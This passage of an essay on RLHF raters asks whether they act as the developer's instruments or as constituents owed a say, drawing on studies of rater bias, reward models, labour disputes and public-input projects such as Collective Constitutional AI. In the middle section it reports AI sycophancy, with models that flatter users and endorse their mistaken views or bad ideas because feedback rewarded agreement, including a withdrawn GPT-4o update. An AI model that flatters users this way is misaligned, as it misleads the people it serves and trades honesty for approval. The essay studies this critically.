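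Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer. Their results support this when including more perspectives means counting dissenting raters instead of letting the majority outvote them. The results don't show that a more diverse group of raters produces a safer model than a less diverse one, because the groups they compared were each fairly uniform.

### Whose standard measured the difference

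Conservative and Black participants rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. A likely explanation is that training preserves answers that raters mark highly, so generous raters change the model less than strict ones do.

Whether a model scores lower also depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to every model, and that standard may be closer to the liberal and White participants' than to the others'. A Black participant might find the model trained on Black participants' ratings sensitive to her feelings and the other one gushing. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but this doesn't show which group's standard the experts shared. A better test would have members of each group compare the two models without knowing which was which. If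 each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, that would be much stronger evidence for the constituent view than a difference in GPT-4o-mini's scores.

The experiment may also overstate how much the choice of raters matters in ordinary training. All the requests concerned gender, and one asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to reply as someone who believed in patriarchy. Women and men probably disagree less about answers to everyday requests, such as those for recipes. The definitions were also only a sentence long, and Röttger's hate speech experiment suggests that raters with so little guidance fall back on their own views.

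However, sex, party and ethnicity are crude ways of choosing raters, because people within every group disagreed a good deal about toxicity. A developer that selected raters by how they judge, such as by hiring only people who think a chat model should never name a drug, could expect to change the model more than one that replaced men with women.

### Agreement, confidence and length

Raters' judgment also leaves habits in the model that no known guideline called for, such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that raters in Anthropic's helpfulness data were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. In a separate experiment, people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

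Anthropic had the crowdworkers who made those choices judge their own conversations with the model, so an answer that agreed with the user also agreed with the person rating it. The crowdworkers may have favored such answers because they liked being told they were right, without having any opinion about how a chat model should treat people who are wrong.

Ordinary users appear to have the same weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse their doubts and bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. These users weren't hired raters and had no guidelines, so hiring a different team of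 raters would probably not remove the taste for flattery. Guidelines that tell raters to check the facts first might restrain it.

Confidence has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive a model's answers sounded and found that crowdworkers checking for errors noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. A rater who misses an error because the answer sounds confident has made a mistake by her own standard as well as the developer's, since she was trying to find errors.

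Length is harder to classify. Singhal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that rewarding length alone could reproduce most of the improvement from RLHF in their experiments. But length was the most common theme in the disputed pairs that Zhang's team examined, so raters don't all want the same amount of text. A general preference for longer answers would survive a change of raters, but how much longer a model's answers become could depend on whom the developer hired.

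If every team of raters rewards flattery, replacing one team with another won't remove it from the model. The flattery is then evidence that human judgment shapes the model, but not that these particular raters' judgment does. Rewarding flattery is also a habit for the developer to correct rather than respect, like a hurried rater's habit of always picking the longer answer. The case for treating raters as constituents depends on judgments that would differ between teams and that raters would defend if asked. A woman who calls an answer toxic because it demeans women is making such a judgment, and the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings may reflect it.

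In Ali's figures, training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, and the difference between female and male raters was 0.035, about a seventh as large. The comparison is rough because the groups' training sets were smaller. Still, most of the reduction probably didn't depend on whether men or women did the rating. It could have come from the definition of toxicity or from a dislike of abuse that nearly everyone shares. Only an experiment that also changed the definition could separate the two.

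### What a reward model keeps and what it loses

Finding a trait in a trained model doesn't establish that raters put it there. It may already have been in the language model, or come from an earlier dataset. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by comparing two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both had learned from three earlier datasets, and the second had also learned from 160,800 pairs of answers judged by Anthropic's crowdworkers.

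The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, mark every text for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive tone. They then estimated how much each feature added to the score:

score = a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + error

Each f is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The number a is a starting value for the conversation, and each b is the number of points associated with a feature when the others stay the same. Suppose harmlessness is worth 2 points and eloquence 1. An answer that is harmless but clumsy then scores one point more than one that is eloquent but harmful.

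After the reward model was trained on the crowdworkers' choices, the value it gave harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the value it gave eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The trained model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Anthropic had asked the crowdworkers to judge help and harm, so this shift is what the instrument view would predict. The model already favored eloquence before it was trained on these labels, so Anthropic's crowdworkers can't have been the original source of that preference, though raters who worked on the earlier datasets might have been.

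Tone still influenced the reward model, though nobody had asked for this. Revel and colleagues had another model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and looked for cases where the reward model stopped agreeing with the crowdworker. The odds of this were about 13% higher when the rewording made the preferred answer less positive, and about 12% higher when it made the rejected one more positive. The effect is small, and the researchers suggest that the underlying language model's earlier training could be partly responsible, which would make the effect a poor example of raters' influence.

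After training, the reward model still gave the rejected answer the higher score in 26% of the pairs, down from 43%. The labels it failed to reproduce were often unusual. When GPT-4 Turbo favored one of the two answers, it agreed with the crowdworker in 86% of the pairs where both reward models had done so, but in only 34% of the pairs where both had disagreed with the crowdworker.

Some of those labels must have been mistakes, which a developer would be glad to lose. Others may have been considered judgments by people who saw something most of their colleagues missed. For example, a nurse might reject a friendly, well-organized answer because it includes a drug that is dangerous for the patient. Raters generally favor such answers, so a reward model that can't recognize the danger will treat her label as an exception. Her label may still narrow the gap between the model's scores for the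 two answers without reversing their order. These reward models had only 435 million parameters, and a larger one might learn more of the exceptions. But a pattern shared by many raters will generally affect a reward model more than one rater's expert objection, so the best examples for the view that raters are constituents may also be the judgments most easily lost.

### What raters believe about the machine

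Two teams can share the same values and guidelines and still choose differently because they have different expectations of the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer, safe one. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff route. If the trained car sometimes swerves, that preference could send it off the cliff.

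The researchers calculated how much such a mistaken belief can cost in a simplified setting. Suppose a rater misjudges the long-run value of one action in one situation by δ. The trained system's expected total reward can then fall short of the best achievable by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20. The result assumes that raters compare single steps and never choose at random, and that the system obeys every preference, so it doesn't translate directly into a figure for chat models.

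Dandekar and colleagues also found, in a study with people, that beliefs about the system's abilities significantly affected preferences and that simple priming could change those beliefs. Such beliefs could also affect how raters label the ibuprofen pair. One rater might choose answer A because she expects the chat model to ask about the father's liver in its next message. Another might choose B because he expects it to have forgotten the blood thinner by then. Their labels would differ, and models trained on labels from two teams of such raters might differ too, because of guesses about a model that the developer knows better than the raters do. The developer could remove much of this difference by telling raters what the model can do, without saying which answer to prefer.

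### A mark left by the guidelines

InstructGPT tends to hedge, which Ouyang and colleagues tentatively attributed to their instructing contractors to reward epistemic humility. The hedging may therefore reflect the developer's instruction rather than the contractors' own preferences. If Hosking's crowdworkers are typical, people without such an instruction are easily impressed by confidence, so the contractors may even have rated against their own inclinations.

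But OpenAI didn't want hedging everywhere. Its instructions for the final evaluations gave the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, where a good answer should reject the premise instead of replying "It's not totally clear". OpenAI also told contractors in these instructions to favor answers that weren't long or rambling, but InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging replies to simple questions. If the humility instruction caused this, OpenAI's words shaped the model in a way OpenAI hadn't chosen. Under the instrument view, this can count as OpenAI's influence, but not as raters faithfully carrying out OpenAI's judgment.

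Some faults may come from the training prompts rather than from the guidelines or the raters. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it accepted false premises because few prompts in the training set contained them. Most of the prompts used to train the reward model came from OpenAI's customers, so what customers asked may have mattered more here than how anyone judged the answers.

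Nobody has published a test that shows whether the model's hedging came from the instructions or from the contractors' own judgment. OpenAI could have had the same contractors rank the same answers without the sentence about humility, trained a second model on the new rankings, and asked it about the cannonball and the pumpkin. A plain answer would have suggested that the sentence caused the hedging. If the second model had hedged too, OpenAI could have repeated the work with a different team to find out whether these contractors particularly favored caution.

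## What would be owed to raters if they are constituents

Even if a developer accepts that its chat model contains raters' own judgment, and that a different team of raters would have produced a different model, it still has to decide what it owes them. Raters might have a good claim to a fair wage, or to an honest account of how the developer uses their labels, without any claim to a binding vote.

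### What developers owe raters as workers

Developers owe raters some duties whether raters are instruments or constituents, because a rater who only applies the developer's rules can still be underpaid or lose her job unfairly. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include several large AI companies, advises developers to pay raters at least a local living wage, test each task before launching it, provide clear instructions and keep a channel open for questions. Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, scores online work platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Its representation standard covers workers' ability to organize and bargain, but not a say in how a chat model treats patients.

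In September 2025 *Wired* reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied raters for Google's AI products, had laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and working conditions. Some raters had been organizing with the Alphabet Workers Union, and two people complained to the US labor board that they had lost their jobs unfairly. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. Surge AI, which supplies raters to AI developers, was sued in California that year for allegedly misclassifying workers as independent contractors. US labor law does not protect independent contractors who try to form a union.

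Nobody in these disputes had to show that raters' opinions had shaped a model. But working conditions can affect labels. One of Google's raters told *The Guardian* that the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, though she still had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words. If a union won back the lost 15 minutes, raters would probably catch more false statements. They would then have influenced the model through ordinary bargaining, without anyone treating them as constituents.

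### Having contributed to the model

Raters might claim a say because they helped to make the product. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) makes a broad version of this argument, that people produce data together and should therefore own and manage it together. But this would also give a say to everyone whose writing trained the language model, and raters supply only a small share of that text. It would even give a say to a hurried rater who always picks the longer answer, though the developer has no reason to respect his choices.

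People who help make something can usually expect fair pay and honest treatment but not control over it, just as a bricklayer has no say in who lives in the house. Their contribution does support a duty to tell them what their work is for. As *Power to the People?* (2022) puts it, "To participate, requires knowing that one is participating." A rater should know whether her labels will train a chat model, test one or train an automatic grader. According to *Wired*, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system that could do the rating itself. A rater who knew this might have asked for more money or looked for another job.

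Notice should also cover the kind of judgment the developer wants. If it advertises for people to apply company policy and then asks them whether a machine should give medical advice, it is getting a kind of judgment it didn't describe. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, argue that people whose activity improves a machine learning system should be able to consent, opt out and receive compensation. They were thinking mainly of unpaid users, such as people who identify traffic lights to prove they are human, but developers could also let paid raters skip moral questions without losing income.

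A developer could also credit its raters by name, the way film crews are credited. This would cost little, but each rater should choose whether to be named, because a rater who followed a guideline she disagreed with may not want her name on the result.

### Being affected by it

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. Raters use chat models, and some may lose work to automatic graders, but a popular chat model affects millions of other people at least as much. If being affected gives people a right to a say, a team of 40 contractors should have no more say than any other 40 people affected as much. The raters' influence over the labels would then be an unfair advantage, and the developer should reduce it.

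No developer could consult everyone its model affects, so in practice the principle supports a more limited form of consultation. A developer planning a rule about medical advice could give patients, carers and pharmacists a voice by asking them to comment on a draft, then explaining which comments it rejected and why. A rater whose father takes a blood thinner would also have a claim to be heard, but because the rule could affect her father, not because of her job.

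Coyne distinguishes two reasons for including different kinds of people. A developer that wants to know what the community thinks needs a group that matches the population, while one that wants to discover harms outsiders overlook needs variety, and proportions matter less. Suppose 1% of the population has a condition that makes a common painkiller dangerous. A random panel of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so a developer looking for harms should invite people with the condition deliberately.

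### Representing a wider public

Philosophers have traced authority to consent, fairness, useful results and democratic representation, and Coyne thinks none of these gives a lone rater authority. Ordinary rater teams meet neither of his two conditions for a group to have authority, because they aren't a representative sample and no developer has agreed to let them decide. A contractor hired them, often for speed or agreement with the staff, and the public doesn't know who they are.

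In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin showed that people use "representative" to mean someone whom others authorized, someone who resembles them, or someone who acts in their interests. Careful sampling can produce a panel that resembles the public, but resemblance alone doesn't mean the public authorized the panel or can remove it.

A representative also has to know whether to follow instructions or her own judgment. After the Bristol election of 1774, Henry Cruger, one of the city's two new members of parliament, promised to follow his constituents' instructions. The other, Edmund Burke, refused, telling the voters, "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment." By the next election, in 1780, he had become so unpopular in Bristol that he withdrew.

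A rater's guidelines resemble the instructions that Cruger accepted, except that they come from the developer instead of the people she would represent. Obeying them may make her a good employee, but it doesn't make her the public's delegate. Burke's view implies that members of a panel should hear the evidence about bleeding and paracetamol and then decide for themselves whether a chat model should name drugs. Cruger's view implies that they should vote as people like them would wish, in which case the developer could run a survey instead.

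Pitkin thought that a representative has to use her own judgment, but that she owes the people she represents a good explanation if she repeatedly goes against their wishes. An ordinary preference label can't provide that explanation, because it contains no reasons and the public never sees it.

If raters represent the public, the developer should select a group that resembles it and stop removing people for disagreeing with the staff. It should also record and publish how the raters divided and what each side thought. Buyl and colleagues warn that without reasons or accountability, alignment could become a "kangaroo court". Publishing the record wouldn't give the losing side any power, but it would let outsiders see, for example, that 40% of the panel had objected.

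### Having been promised a say

The simplest reason a developer would owe raters a say is that it promised them one. If it tells 1,000 panel members that it will follow their vote on naming painkillers, it wrongs them by ignoring the result. Before the vote, it should announce which outcomes it would refuse, such as any that break the law. Afterwards, it should publish the result and, if it refuses to follow it, explain which of those limits applies. It can't add a new limit because it dislikes the result. Telling raters to use their best judgment isn't such a promise, because employers routinely say this to people whose decisions they can overrule.

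This ground does little for raters at companies that have promised nothing. However, Coyne says only that developers "likely" have to consent, and some institutions don't depend on a company's consent. German law, for example, gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees. A legislature could similarly give raters a right to a hearing. But a common argument for such laws, that employees spend their working lives under the company's orders, supports giving raters a say over deadlines and audits better than a say over what a chat model tells its users.

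### Whether raters would gain power at others' expense

A binding vote for raters could take influence away from people with a better claim to it. Suppose users complain that a chat model is too cautious about medicine, and the developer wants to make it less so. If 40 raters could block the change, users would have less influence than before. Users could switch to another company's model, and citizens can vote for a government that regulates the developer, but neither group can vote the raters out.

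Supporters of the constituent view can answer that the developer holds this power now, and the public can't vote out its staff either. That is a good reason to limit what the staff can decide alone, but it doesn't show that the power should go to raters rather than to users, regulators or a panel chosen by lot.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that broader participation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, has moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making more democratic.

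His objections don't all apply equally to raters. The cost of consulting them is modest because the developer already pays them to read the answers. The duplication objection is stronger, since a legislature can decide whether chat models may give medical advice, and its members answer to voters. But no legislature will decide thousands of smaller questions, such as whether a reply to a worried son should name paracetamol, so someone else must settle them.

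*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) argues that eight seemingly plausible arguments against democratizing AI rest on misconceptions. Even if the paper is right about all eight, the public gains more from its case than raters do, because being hired to label data doesn't make someone a better representative of the public.

### Matching the role to the question

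Coyne's own advice is to stop looking for a single role. A developer should divide the work into separate questions, decide which role suits each one, and then select, instruct and check raters accordingly. He gives four examples:

| Kind of question | Example | Recommended role | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about what users like | No answer is correct, and the product belongs to the developer |
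| Facts | Is the model right about a drug dose? | Evidence about a fact | There is a correct answer, and the staff have no special knowledge of it |
| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about community views | The answer depends on the community's standards |
| Political controversy | Should the model state who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Authority | The choice raises a question of democratic legitimacy |

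Under this scheme, raters would have a binding say on few of the questions they now answer. Many of the disagreements that Zhang's team examined arose from length and format, which Coyne would leave largely to the developer as matters of style. He also thinks the developer has a reputation to protect, and perhaps an interest in free expression, when its model talks to users.

The ibuprofen pair raises several of these questions. The gentler tone of answer B is a matter of style. Whether paracetamol is safe for the father is a matter of fact, so the developer should ask pharmacists. Whether a chat model should name any drug for a patient it can't examine is harder to classify. The answer depends partly on how often such advice harms people, but people who agreed about the risk could still disagree about whether to accept it. Coyne thinks extension and authority can both suit questions on which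 reasonable people persistently disagree.

Treating raters as an extension of the developer makes it clear who must answer for any harm, but giving them authority avoids leaving decisions with a large public impact to a few unelected designers. Coyne favors authority for political controversies but gives no general rule for how much impact a decision must have before the public should make it.

In the election example, who won is a fact, so a panel shouldn't be able to make a model name the wrong winner. It could reasonably decide only whether the model answers or declines. Coyne's condition that a verdict must be reasonable would probably rule out anything else.

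Someone also has to classify the questions, and the classification determines who decides them. For example, a developer keeps the decision about naming painkillers if it treats this as part of its product's style rather than as a public controversy. A similar problem arises when answers to separate questions conflict, such as when A is more useful and B is safer. Coyne suggests asking which of the three roles should settle such conflicts, but someone has to choose that role too, and at present the developer does.

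### Asking the public instead

Developers have experimented with giving outsiders a deliberate say, mostly by recruiting new people rather than consulting their existing raters. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the project that supplied the 21 principles for Buyl's study, Anthropic trained a model on rules from the public. The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and told them that the rules would train a chatbot, which meets the duty of notice. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicate, irrelevant and otherwise unsuitable ones.

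Huang and colleagues did not simply take the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement received a score:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

The cutoff was about 0.72. Suppose 95% of group 1, which contains two thirds of the participants, support a rule, but only half of group 2 do. About 80% of all participants support the rule, but its score is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, so it fails. A rule with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and passes.

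*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. This is slightly unfair, since the score was designed to stop a large group from outvoting a smaller one. But the score protects only the groups the software finds. If a tenth of the population rejects a rule, everyone else accepts it, and the objectors are spread evenly across both groups, the score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the rule passes. People with a rare illness could easily be outvoted this way.

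The researchers also made choices that affected the outcome. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and they set the cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model. Huang and colleagues disclose these choices and had several people check the merging, but the participants didn't approve the final text.

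The resulting model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and the two performed about equally well in mathematics and language. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. The public's role was therefore advisory, and Anthropic could accept or reject its suggestions.

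The public also did not replace raters. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, and the public was never asked to review those judgments. The project left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. Much of the discretion at issue therefore stayed with earlier raters and with the model.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge particular answers instead of general rules. Each person ranked four answers to each of five to 20 sensitive requests and explained their choices. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the larger disagreements into proposed changes to the spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

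The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the spec leaves a lot open and that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the text. Some of the public's agreement with the spec may therefore reflect agreement with the people whose preferences were used to train the model.

OpenAI had reasons for keeping the final decision. Participants judged each request separately, so nobody had asked them whether a permissive rule might enable large-scale political manipulation. But the company didn't go back and ask them about this, or whether the final proposals matched what they meant. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority.

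A follow-up project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), came closer to recording dissent. It published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers. Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each request and could add their own, though nobody else rated the ones they added. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to leave out moral and religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or discuss men's power over women. The full dataset keeps all these criteria, but a shorter version keeps at most four compatible ones per request. For the Senegal request, the shorter version includes gender equality but omits the Islamic context.

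Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Yet in their test the two versions gave the same ranking for about 90% of answer pairs, so recording dissent rarely changed which answer scored higher. It does let critics see what the summary left out.

### Participation-washing and responsibility laundering

Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for involving people in a way that makes a project look fair without giving them real influence. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Ordinary rating is work, and the Anthropic and OpenAI projects were consultation. Justice would require a long partnership that benefits both sides, and Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company selling a product worldwide can offer one. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) compares their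 scheme with Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" from 1969, which ranks public participation by how much power citizens gain. Arnstein placed consultation below partnership and citizen control, and called it tokenism if nothing guarantees that officials will act on what they hear.

The forum post *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* criticizes an OpenAI program that funded experiments in democratic input. It describes participation in the program as purely advisory and says the company's efforts look more like market research. An advisory role isn't necessarily a sham, though. OpenAI's account of collective alignment states plainly that internal reviewers decided what to adopt, and it lists legitimacy among the project's unresolved problems. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of AI, which is a large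 claim for a survey of 1,000 people whose recommendations the company can reject.

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that companies also need to let the public contest their decisions, but tend to favor orderly, structured participation. For raters, this might mean being able to challenge a guideline after the developer adopts it, as well as commenting on a draft.

A developer engages in responsibility laundering when it credits raters or a panel with decisions it kept for itself, which goes further than holding an empty consultation. Coyne adapts the idea from "agency laundering", a concept described by the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. When the model causes harm, the developer can shift some of the blame to the panel, even though it gave the panel no control.

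How often a developer follows its panel is weak evidence against this charge. Suppose a panel votes on 40 questions, and the staff already agree with 34 of the results. The developer adopts those 34, ignores the other six and announces that it followed the public 85% of the time. The model is the same as it would have been if nobody had voted. To tell whether the panel had any authority, an outsider would need to see the six disagreements, what the developer did about them, and whether it had announced before the vote its reasons for refusing a result.

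A developer that followed all 40 votes would still be responsible for the result, because it chose the questions, decided to let a panel answer them and released the model. If the panel voted to let the model name painkillers and a patient came to harm, the developer would have kept its promise to the panel but would still be accountable to the patient.
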